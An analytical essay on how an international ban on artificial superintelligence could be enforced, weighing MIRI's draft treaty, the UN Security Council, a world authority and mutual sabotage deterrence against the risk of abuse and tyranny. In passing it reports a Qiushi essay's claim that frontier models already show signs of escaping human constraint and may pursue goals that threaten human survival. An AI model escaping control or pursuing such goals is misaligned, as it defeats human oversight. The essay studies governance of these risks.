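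The Security Council has no army. The Charter's drafters expected governments to put troops at its disposal, but none ever signed the necessary agreements, so the Council authorises willing states to fight. How quickly it does this varies widely. In June 1950 it called on members to defend South Korea two days after the North invaded, but only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In 2011 Western aircraft began bombing Libya 21 days after the Council's first resolution on the crisis there. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council took 119 days to authorise force, and the bombing began on day 168. A delay that long would exceed the 146 days that the 20,000 chips in the earlier example need to perform 10^26 FLOP.

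Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a resolution. If each had an independent 90% chance of letting a strike go ahead, all five would do so about 59% of the time (0.9^5), compared with 81% for a council of two. Permanent members can also veto action against themselves, because the Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from votes on a peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions or force. Baruch proposed an exception for atomic weapons, but it never took effect.

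The permanent members once agreed to a rule under which a veto could restore sanctions rather than block them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could complain of a serious breach, and the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, though Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A similar rule could make sanctions on an illegal AI project nearly automatic. But the permanent members accepted the snapback because the target was Iran, and none of them has agreed to one aimed at itself.

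### A world authority

A world authority could in principle hold the United States and China to the same rules as everyone else, and it would not have to govern anything besides AI. From 1952, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community could give binding orders to coal and steel companies in six countries and fine those that disobeyed, while national governments kept control of most other things. An AI authority of this kind might own the world's large data centres, or hold the only keys that allow advanced chips to run.

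The High Authority depended on national officials to collect its fines. If an AI authority tried to close an American data centre, American troops might block it. The authority would need either stronger forces than the United States has or chips that nobody could run without its permission. Chips that secure do not exist yet.

The great powers would also have to create the authority voluntarily. If they were frightened enough to do that, they would probably keep a simpler agreement too, at least for a while. The authority would be most useful years later, if a new president or party leader was less afraid of ASI and wanted to build it. That is an advantage for a ban meant to last for decades, but it is also why governments would hesitate to give the authority that power.

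### What the MIRI draft creates

MIRI's team chose the coalition. The United States and China would look much like a joint government to its ordinary members. The two form the Executive Council, fund the Coalition Technical Body, appoint its head and can veto its decisions. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect for every Party as soon as both agree to it. The others may suggest changes and attend a conference every three years, but they have no vote. A country that objected to a new rule could only leave, and it would lose its large clusters if it did.

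Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that these two countries lead in AI anyway. They expect that other powerful states, or states with special leverage over AI, might join the Council later. Under the present rules, each newcomer would gain a veto. A Council that admitted Russia, India and the Netherlands might be fairer, but any of its five governments could stop an inspection.

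The United States and China are partners, and neither can give the other orders. Both must approve every challenge inspection, so either can block one at its own sites or in a friendly country. The United States could refuse an inspection in Israel, for example, and China could refuse one in Pakistan.

Article X of the MIRI draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses an important rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. With two members, the equivalent would be an inspection that goes ahead unless both object. The United States and Russia accepted something close to this in the New START treaty of 2010, which let each make 18 inspections a year without asking permission for each one. A right to inspect may go unused, as no state requested a challenge inspection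 in the chemical convention's first 25 years, but the MIRI draft does not grant such a right at all.

The requirement for agreement does not apply to force, because Article XII lets any Party attack alone. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose the governments judge a suspicious site independently, each as accurately as the test in the earlier false-alarm example, which catches 90% of guilty sites and flags 2% of innocent ones.

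| Who must judge the site guilty before anyone acts | Chance of acting against a guilty site | Chance of acting against an innocent site |
|---|---|---|
| Both the United States and China | 81% | 0.04% |
| One named enforcer | 90% | 2% |
| Either the United States or China | 99% | 4% |
| Any one of 20 members able to attack | Almost 100% | 33% |

Philosophers call the problem in the last row the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a drastic step alone, the one most mistaken about the facts is likely to take it. The real differences would be smaller than the table shows, because governments that share intelligence tend to make the same mistakes and few members could bomb a distant country.

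But the MIRI draft applies the first row to inspections, where a mistake would embarrass the host and expose a few secrets, and the last row to bombing, where a mistake could start a war. It would make more sense to let either leading power order an inspection and require both to approve an attack on a third country. Someone who thinks ASI would certainly kill everyone might still prefer the last row, because it almost never spares a site that violates the ban.

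Under the MIRI draft, therefore, something close to a sovereign makes the rules for the lesser members, the two leaders deal with each other as partners, and each member may use force itself to enforce the ban. Hobbes wanted people to give up their arms to one ruler, whereas here every member keeps its own and the others promise in advance not to object when it uses them properly.

### A small state outside the agreement

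Suppose the 20,000 chips belong to a rich country that has no nuclear weapons and never signed the ban. Any of the four enforcers could probably stop it. The United States could bomb the site within days, but if China disapproved, the country might ask China for protection or replacement chips.

The main advantage of a coalition is that a country trying to build superintelligence would have nobody else to ask for help. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all saying plainly that they see any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They think even a leader who disagreed "probably wouldn't want to try their luck against that coalition". This seems right for most small states. The coalition could also reward countries for joining, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering security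 and access to AI infrastructure.

The Security Council could enforce the ban as well as the coalition if no permanent member wanted to protect the target country. Its approval would also give the use of force a legal basis that the coalition lacks. If the Council was too slow, the coalition could ask it for standing permission before any violation. The permanent members would want to word this carefully, because ending an open-ended permission takes another resolution, which any one of them could veto.

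A world authority would treat the case as an ordinary crime, because its rules would apply in every country. The owner would probably have needed the authority's permission to switch the chips on.

### North Korea

Even without its nuclear bombs, North Korea has enough artillery within range of Seoul to do terrible damage. It also has defence treaties with China (signed in 1961) and Russia (signed in 2024). An American strike without consulting anyone would risk war with all three.

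China's membership in the coalition would remove much of this danger. China could stop chips at the border and cut off most of North Korea's trade and much of its fuel, which would be safer than bombing. But Russia could make up some of the loss, and it has recently been more willing than China to protect North Korea. A coalition led by only two powers would need Russia to help, or at least not to interfere.

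The Security Council can impose sanctions only if no permanent member vetoes them. Scher and colleagues cite its 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The Council imposed those sanctions five days after the country's first nuclear test, when no permanent member objected. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed tougher sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the panel of experts that monitored the existing ones. A world authority would also have trouble with North Korea, since it would have to disarm the country before it could enforce its orders there.

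Supporters of a ban think fear of ASI would be the main reason countries complied. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war, and that they would avoid ASI for the same reason if they understood it. But they built nuclear weapons because they expected the weapons to keep them alive. To avoid ASI, they would have to see it as a threat to themselves rather than a better weapon, and a warning from their enemies is unlikely to persuade them. A warning from China would probably be more convincing.

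### The United States or China itself

The hardest case is a violation by one of the two leading powers, because nobody is strong enough to make them comply. If one dominant state enforced the ban, nobody would enforce it against that state. If the Security Council enforced it, the violator would veto any action. Under the MIRI draft, the violator could block both the inspection and the finding of guilt, and the other leading power could then attack alone and risk nuclear war. A world authority could in theory act, but only if the great powers had already given up the means to resist it.

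The United States and China would therefore have to watch each other. Under Article X, each uses its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and neither may interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Washington could still reach its own conclusion about China even if China stopped the Council from finding it guilty.

Treaties have operated without a higher authority before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew because nobody could make Russia comply, and leaving freed it from the same limits.

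The threat to build ASI too can be enough to deter a rival from cheating on the ban. In the earlier game in which leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, a state got 0 points if both held off, 10 if it built ASI alone and −9 if both built. Suppose a cheat has a probability p of being caught early enough for the other side to join the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 10 × (1 − p) − 9 × p points on average, which is less than 0 if p is above 10/19, or about 53%, so inspectors and spies would not have to catch every cheat. In the second game, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth less than 0 even without monitoring.

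This reasoning has a serious weakness for ASI. After a missile treaty fails, the injured side can build missiles and be roughly as safe as before. If a ban on ASI fails, the equivalent response is to build ASI, which the ban's supporters consider suicidal. A government that agreed with them could not credibly threaten to join the race. It could still rebuild its chip stocks, cut off trade or threaten to attack, but threatening to attack brings back the danger of nuclear war. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves.

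Verification is weakest at military sites. Shared fear of superintelligence can give both governments a reason to comply, but that fear may not last. A new leader might be less worried than the last one, or might worry more about the rival government than about superintelligence.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips, memory and materials that even the two leading powers need. They could put some pressure on a violator by jointly refusing to supply it, which is a good argument for giving them a vote on the Council. But the violator would still have the millions of chips it already owned, so a boycott could make a long project harder but would not stop one that was nearly finished.

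### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American government rejected even international rules not backed by force. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch the technology. Earlier that month, he had called the danger to human existence a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

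Trump's position softened a little in November. At a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Berkowitz reported that the White House had said in September that the two countries' new dialogue would meet by November. Trump seems much more willing to make arrangements with Xi than to accept anything run by the UN. That preference suits MIRI's design better than the alternatives, but an arrangement that left American laboratories free to keep their lead would set no limits on them to enforce.

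Chinese officials used stronger language about the danger. In Shenzhen, Xi urged China and the United States to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

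Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The essay adds that no single country can manage such risks.

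This is close to MIRI's premise, but the conclusion is very different. Qing Yuan wants gradual progress towards a flexible and inclusive framework, and criticises countries that impose export controls and bypass the UN to form exclusive clubs. A Council of two largely fits that description, although China would be a member. jacquesthibs notes that the essay does not call for slowing AI down and may express only the journal's own view. The head of Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". China also has its own institutions to promote. It formally proposed a global AI organisation in July 2025, and one opened in Shanghai in 2026.

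Many other governments wanted more control than either leader did. Roytburg reported that the 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September did not include the United States or China. Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the General Assembly that Cold War rivals had managed a shared danger, and he proposed a risk-management system with independent oversight, according to Jeong (정, 2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* ("AI debate was hotter than nuclear weapons on the UN General Assembly's first day").

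At the same meeting President Macron of France invited countries to pool their money and computing power to build frontier open-source models, so that nobody would be a vassal of the great powers. The MIRI draft would forbid that project. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, says, as *Qiushi* does, that no state can manage all the risks alone, but its purpose is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption".

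The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, at a session organised by France. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Yoshua Bengio warned of a danger that "none can contain alone". The American government again rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Given those positions, the United States would probably veto any resolution that limited training. The UN's newer bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue that first met in Geneva in July, can advise governments but not compel them.

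Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology companies' warnings require urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. Harold Koh was once the State Department's chief lawyer, so the argument comes from close to the American foreign-policy establishment, though not from the current government. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

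An audit can show that a developer has broken a rule, but someone still has to make the developer stop. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, recommends a dedicated institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but it has to turn to the Security Council for sanctions or force, and the United States and China would each still have a veto there.

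## What would restrain the enforcer

Hobbes thought frightened people should submit to a ruler strong enough to protect them from one another. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke replied that this assumes people are so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men. If nobody can judge the ruler, his subjects have no more legal protection against him than they had against one another before he ruled.

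Locke still wanted a government, but one with settled laws and impartial judges, whose rulers would forfeit their power if they abused it. His objection applies to the MIRI draft wherever the enforcers have discretion and nobody can overrule them.

### Discretion in the MIRI draft

The director-general of the Coalition Technical Body can make emergency changes to the training limits, the size of cluster that owners must declare and the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes last thirty days without American and Chinese approval, but the draft does not stop the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31. If an emergency order lowered the limit for unsupervised training from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, a university running a job of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which needed no permission the day before, would be presumed to be trying to build ASI. Any Party could then cite that presumption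 as grounds for a Protective Action. A government is unlikely to bomb a university for this reason, but one that already wanted to attack could use it as an excuse.

Locke accepted that rulers need some freedom to act without a law, because legislators cannot foresee everything. But he also asked who should judge whether they had used that freedom well. Here the United States or China could presumably veto the emergency order at once, but no other Party could.

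The AI Technique Whitelist gives officials a less visible power, since they decide when to add a new method. Even if a training run uses only listed methods, the American or Chinese inspectors can refuse it without giving reasons. The draft provides no appeal, so they could hold back a foreign competitor without admitting it.

The two leaders can also amend the agreement for every member. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but under Article XIV the support of the two leaders is enough. Washington and Beijing could, for example, delete the clause against regime change after sending the other members an explanation. An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, but treaty law lets an agreement provide otherwise, and this one does.

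States outside the agreement would depend on the coalition for much more than AI. Article VI restricts sales of AI chips to them and requires the Technical Body's permission to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That technology dates from about 2011, so the rule covers the main processors in almost every phone and laptop now on sale. The coalition could use this rule to pressure a country over issues unrelated to superintelligence. These states could still rent AI chips located in member countries, though Scher and colleagues mention cutting off that access too if necessary.

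A member that disliked all this could leave, but would have to give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. That would be ruinous for South Korea, whose largest export is semiconductors. The countries with the most to offer the coalition would therefore find it hardest to leave in protest.

### Attacks on a pretext and surveillance of opponents

The draft forbids attackers to use a Protective Action as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The Security Council set a similar limit in March 2011, when it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya and ruled out an occupation. Within a month the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, and NATO went on bombing until rebels killed him. Russia, which had let the Libya resolution pass, cited Libya when it vetoed a resolution on Syria that October.

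The leaders argued in their defence that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi ruled. An enforcer could argue just as easily that a government determined to build ASI would try again unless it was replaced. That argument might be true, which would make the limit harder to apply.

Attackers might also refuse to stop. If the United States were the attacker, it could vote against certifying that the forbidden work had ceased, and dispute any evidence that the target had destroyed its chips. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions on Iraq should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. That gave Saddam Hussein less reason to meet them. A government under attack for its AI programme would likewise have less reason to comply if it expected the attacks to continue anyway.

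The most likely domestic abuse is surveillance of political opponents. In 1963 the FBI got permission to tap Martin Luther King's telephones because it suspected one of his advisers of communist links. It then collected material about his private life and used it to try to discredit him. The MIRI draft requires proportionate penalties for forbidden research, but its articles contain no right to a fair trial or to see the evidence. An authoritarian government could arrest a computer scientist it considered troublesome, classify the alleged discovery and tell other countries that it was complying with the agreement.

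Scher and colleagues reply that governments already have many of these powers, and they suggest limiting any new ones to a narrow purpose, sharing control among several countries and making the system more transparent. American courts could enforce some limits, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate owners whose chips it seized. China has no courts independent of the Communist Party, so a Chinese researcher would have to rely on foreign governments, which would probably care more about whether China was building ASI than about the researcher.

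### A permanent divide, and secret work by the enforcers

The ban would freeze the present distribution of AI. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would prevent a country without a leading model from training one, while American and Chinese companies could keep running models trained with far more. Under Article XIII, Parties gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. Brazil or France might have to rent its best AI from the United States and China for decades, or make do with the older models that anyone can download.

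The Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has lasted, since the five states that promised to negotiate disarmament still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years later. The MIRI draft is fairer in one way, because a non-Party can regain access to chips by joining. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries pool resources on the way to an agreement, so that more of them could benefit from AI without having their own programmes, but the draft does not require this or any other sharing of models.

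The leaders might also break the ban themselves. They have the most chips, the best researchers and military sites where foreign inspectors would see least. If one of them cheated and succeeded, it would gain an even greater advantage than from winning an open race, because the ban would have stopped everyone else from catching up.

Each leader has good reason to watch for this in the other. Their rivalry is the most reliable restraint in the arrangement, and it does not depend on either being well-meaning. But it would give the rest of the world little protection when the two agreed. If both governments wanted special authorisation for a joint project that other countries thought reckless, nobody else could veto it.

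The table applies Locke's test to the draft's main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who could apply it to an ordinary member | Who could apply it to the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each attack | Both leaders, acting together | Nobody without the attacker's consent |
| Ban on conquest and regime change | Both leaders, acting together | The other leader, by threats or sanctions of its own |
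| Expiry of emergency rules after thirty days | Either leader | Either leader |
| Surrender of chips on leaving | Both leaders, with force available to any member | The other leader, at the risk of war |
| Public statement explaining an attack | Anyone who reads it | Anyone who reads it |

The public statement and the expiry rule work about as well against the two leaders as against everyone else. The public statement only informs people, but the expiry rule can undo a decision, because it takes effect when nobody acts. The other safeguards could be rewritten to take effect the same way. For example, an attack could count as unlawful unless the Executive Council approved it within thirty days. The attacker could then no longer block a finding against it, although it could still ignore the finding.

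### The fear of a lasting tyranny

Some critics worry more about a tyranny that never ends than about particular abuses. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the worst governments of the twentieth century did not last longer. Nazi Germany lost a war. The leaders who eventually succeeded Stalin and Mao loosened control, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer countries to be compared with. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that one would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He also warned that fear of other catastrophes might persuade people to accept a world government.

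In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts permanent tyranny, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe because both would destroy humanity's future potential. Anyone who supports a ban to protect that future therefore has to consider the risk of permanent tyranny too.

The MIRI draft would leave about 200 governments in place, and the two most powerful would still be rivals, so it would not create the world government Caplan feared. But a freer country could no longer outgrow the others by developing better AI. If Washington and Beijing ever became close allies, or one came to dominate the other, the system they had built for watching chips and researchers would be useful to a tyrant.

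Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a broader case against global control. He wrote before the MIRI draft existed, so he mainly targets Bostrom's proposals and the 2023 calls for a pause. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that a worldwide system for monitoring computers and scientists might not contain the danger, but would open the way to "highly repressive state controls" on communications and movement. He asks who would set up, pay for and run it, and doubts that every government would let a global body watch all its research in real time. He argues that rogue states would ignore the rules, and that honest scientists might abandon useful work, including some that could have made the world safer, for fear of losing trade secrets or displeasing distant officials.

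Thierer thinks the early atomic age should make people suspicious of such schemes. In *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023), he recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the century did unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. Thierer writes that Russell was wrong and never seriously considered the "different existential risks" that a world government would have brought. This slightly misreports Russell, who also allowed for a third outcome, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population. None of the three happened, so the correction doesn't undermine Thierer's point, but avoiding catastrophe once is weak evidence that the danger was small.

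Several of Thierer's objections do not fit the MIRI draft, which assigns most of the monitoring to national governments, starts with two countries instead of all of them, and concentrates on large clusters and a limited group of researchers. Thierer also asks who would be in charge. The draft names the United States and China, which will not reassure anyone worried about repression. His prediction that no major power would restrict itself while its rivals advanced describes 2026 quite well.

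Thierer considers restrictions most justifiable when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and accepts that countries may sometimes have to act alone or in pairs against a clear threat. Yudkowsky would say that ASI meets that standard. They disagree mainly about how dangerous ASI is, but also about whether officials given emergency powers would stay within them.

Maxwell Tabarrok, whose warning about global totalitarianism Thierer quotes, argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that such reasoning threatens liberal values. People often defend political liberty because it encourages technological progress, and that defence is weaker if a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh all the benefits of progress. When a reader pointed out that Bostrom himself regards surveillance and totalitarianism as enormous risks, Tabarrok conceded that he had been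 "a little sloppy" in describing Bostrom's position, but still thought Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong. Tabarrok's argument should worry people who value liberty only for its results, though anyone who thinks governments have no right to spy on innocent people can still object to surveillance, regardless of technology's benefits or risks.

### The tyranny a race might bring

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, but they think a race to ASI is more likely to end in dictatorship. They expect that if a private company built an ASI that obeyed its owners, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it, with little public oversight. Those people might gain enough economic and military power to rule permanently. A ban would give governments time to decide how such a system should be controlled.

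The figure of one to ten is a guess, and a government might take control from the company first. The argument also applies only if engineers succeed in making ASI obedient, which MIRI considers unlikely. MIRI's position is still consistent, because it expects ASI to kill everyone but thinks that even if ASI did not, its owners might end up ruling everyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows how much risk of tyranny someone might accept from a ban. As in an earlier example, suppose the ban lowers the chance that anyone builds ASI from 50% to 10%, and that a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction. Let p be the chance that ASI, if built, kills everyone, and q the chance that it leads to a permanent dictatorship if it doesn't kill everyone. The ban is worth having if the chance that it produces such a dictatorship itself is below 0.4 × (p + (1 − p) × q).

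| Chance that ASI kills everyone | Chance of permanent dictatorship if it does not | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny from the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 38% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8% |

Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might still support a ban because they fear what the owners of an obedient ASI would do. In the last row, where both dangers look small, even a 1% chance that the ban would lead to permanent tyranny is too high to justify it. The example leaves out temporary abuses and the benefits of AI, both of which count against the ban.

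Yudkowsky cites the example of nuclear inspection, which never produced a world dictatorship. The example is less reassuring about the United States and China, because the International Atomic Energy Agency never had power over the strongest states.

### Narrow mandates

The blog essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* accepts that something like MIRI's monitoring agency may be necessary but argues that it should have only one job. It attributes much of the International Atomic Energy Agency's success to its limited task. If activists used nuclear inspectors to promote women's rights in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility, and the result would be "not a feminist Iran but a nuclear Iran". As a warning, the essay argues that Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression as a pretext for expanding the federal government far beyond its original purposes. Many Americans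 are glad that he did, which is part of the problem, because officials can expand a mandate for reasons that most people approve of.

The essay's model is a fictional global authority from a story by the blogger Scott Alexander. The authority's only task is to ensure that people can leave any society they dislike. An AI enforcer could not give states the same freedom to leave, because a state that left to build ASI would still endanger everyone else. A limited mandate therefore matters more, since a member that objected to new powers could not escape them by leaving.

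The MIRI draft is fairly narrow on paper. It restricts only research that would advance ASI or undermine monitoring, and permits force only to stop ASI. Negotiators could protect these limits by requiring most members to approve any amendment that widened the research restrictions or the grounds for force, while letting the United States and China tighten technical rules quickly. That would give smaller states real influence over the enforcers' powers without slowing the response to a new training method. The two countries could still ignore the vote, just as powerful countries can, by the essay's own account, ignore the atomic agency, but they could no longer claim to be enforcing an agreed rule.

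### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until building ASI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest four conditions for lifting it. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to give AI the aims its makers intend. There would also need to be an established consensus that their methods would work on ASI, and strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. ASI would then have to be developed in a cautious project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, political instability and the concentration of power before lifting the halt.

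Those extra conditions would widen the mandate considerably. A body created to prevent extinction could stay in charge because governments had not solved unemployment, which they may never do. None of the conditions, including the main four, appears in the fifteen articles. The agreement has no end date, and both leaders would have to support an amendment to end it. Either could therefore prolong the halt after the danger had passed, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that would follow.

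The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its members could decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. A similar deadline would force supporters of the AI ban to justify it again. They would object that superintelligence might be just as dangerous in year 25 as in year one, and that a government waiting for the ban to expire could spend the last few years preparing to race to build it.

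The technical conditions would also be hard to judge. One critic of the agreement complained that its ban on so much research would slow the alignment work needed to end the halt. A supporter replied that safety researchers could ask the governing body for more computing power, and that people in the future would know better than anyone today what evidence to require. The draft does let the Technical Body authorise larger runs for safety evaluations. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, so success with weaker systems might be little evidence of success with stronger ones. Someone would eventually have to train a more dangerous model without being sure that the methods would work.

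It is also unclear whose consensus would count. Experts disagree enormously about the danger now, and by then governments would have spent years deciding who could work in the field. If every expert had to agree, a few pessimists could prolong the halt indefinitely. If a simple majority were enough, it might include many people who wanted to resume building. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that scholars of human extinction should state their moral and factual assumptions openly, draw on a wider range of approaches and make judgements about risk more democratic. For the ban, this could mean publishing the evidence and letting all members vote on whether to resume, after hearing from researchers the two leaders had not chosen.

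Under the MIRI draft, the US and Chinese governments would decide whether ASI was safe to build. They would also be well placed to run the monitored project that came next, so they could be judging the safety of a system they expected to control.

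## Ways to hold a halt with less force

Anyone uneasy about giving the United States and China so much power might hope for a halt that needs less coercion. Most of the alternatives would reduce the chance that someone has to bomb a data centre, but each of them fails against some kinds of state.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rival governments might hold each other back without a treaty. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival use ASI to gain permanent dominance. Since both sides know this, neither would make the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

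Under MAIM, sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on unrelated targets. The rival could back down at any stage. The early steps are much milder than an airstrike, because hacking a training run kills nobody. But in its basic form MAIM has no inspectors, no council and no rule against attacking on a pretext. Each government decides for itself when to act, as under Article XII of the MIRI draft.

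MAIM also works differently from nuclear deterrence, which relies on the victim's ability to hit back. In Tan's model, the more damage retaliation would do, the more an attacker must expect to gain for a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile. The loser of a race to ASI cannot retaliate, so rivals have to act before the race ends. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, since the attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to find its uranium.

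According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's project and can sabotage it. David Abecassis of MIRI, who also worked on the MIRI draft, gives a more detailed list of seven conditions. A rival must be unable to reach ASI without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. Those others must also have the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival must care about costs and benefits.

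Abecassis thinks the main problem with MAIM is its red line. Hendrycks gives the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that this might produce ASI before anyone could respond, and that laboratories will approach it gradually. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports the second objection. METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI had probably caused most of the increase, but nobody could name a day on which a foreign government should have acted.

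Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce ASI, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has tested the threat. This is a fair point about vague threats in general, but a recursion would be harder to detect than such a cyberattack. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, while a data centre running a recursion would look the same from outside as it had the week before.

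Jason Ross Arnold discusses this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Governments can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold also imagines a false alarm, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. Each side might strike early because it expects the other to do so.

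Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to ASI would create these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by giving rivals a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a government would threaten sabotage to get inspections, but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Spies could break the circle, because most AI laboratories have poor security. MAIM would then depend on that security staying poor. Delaney draws this conclusion in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* and suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity for laboratories. But poor security also exposes laboratories to theft. If laboratories became hard to hack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

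Critics at the research institute RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a country loses much the same thing whether it gives up its ASI project or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose winning is worth 100 points, the project costs 5, and sabotage works 90% of the time. Trying is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 5, or 5 points on average. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to make trying worse than giving up. Abecassis doubts that it could work that often. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but never stopped them.

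The saboteur could instead threaten something the rival values more than its AI project, but that increases the danger of war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still help against a rival determined to race, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and its defiance would reveal its intentions. Other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which would presumably include military force.

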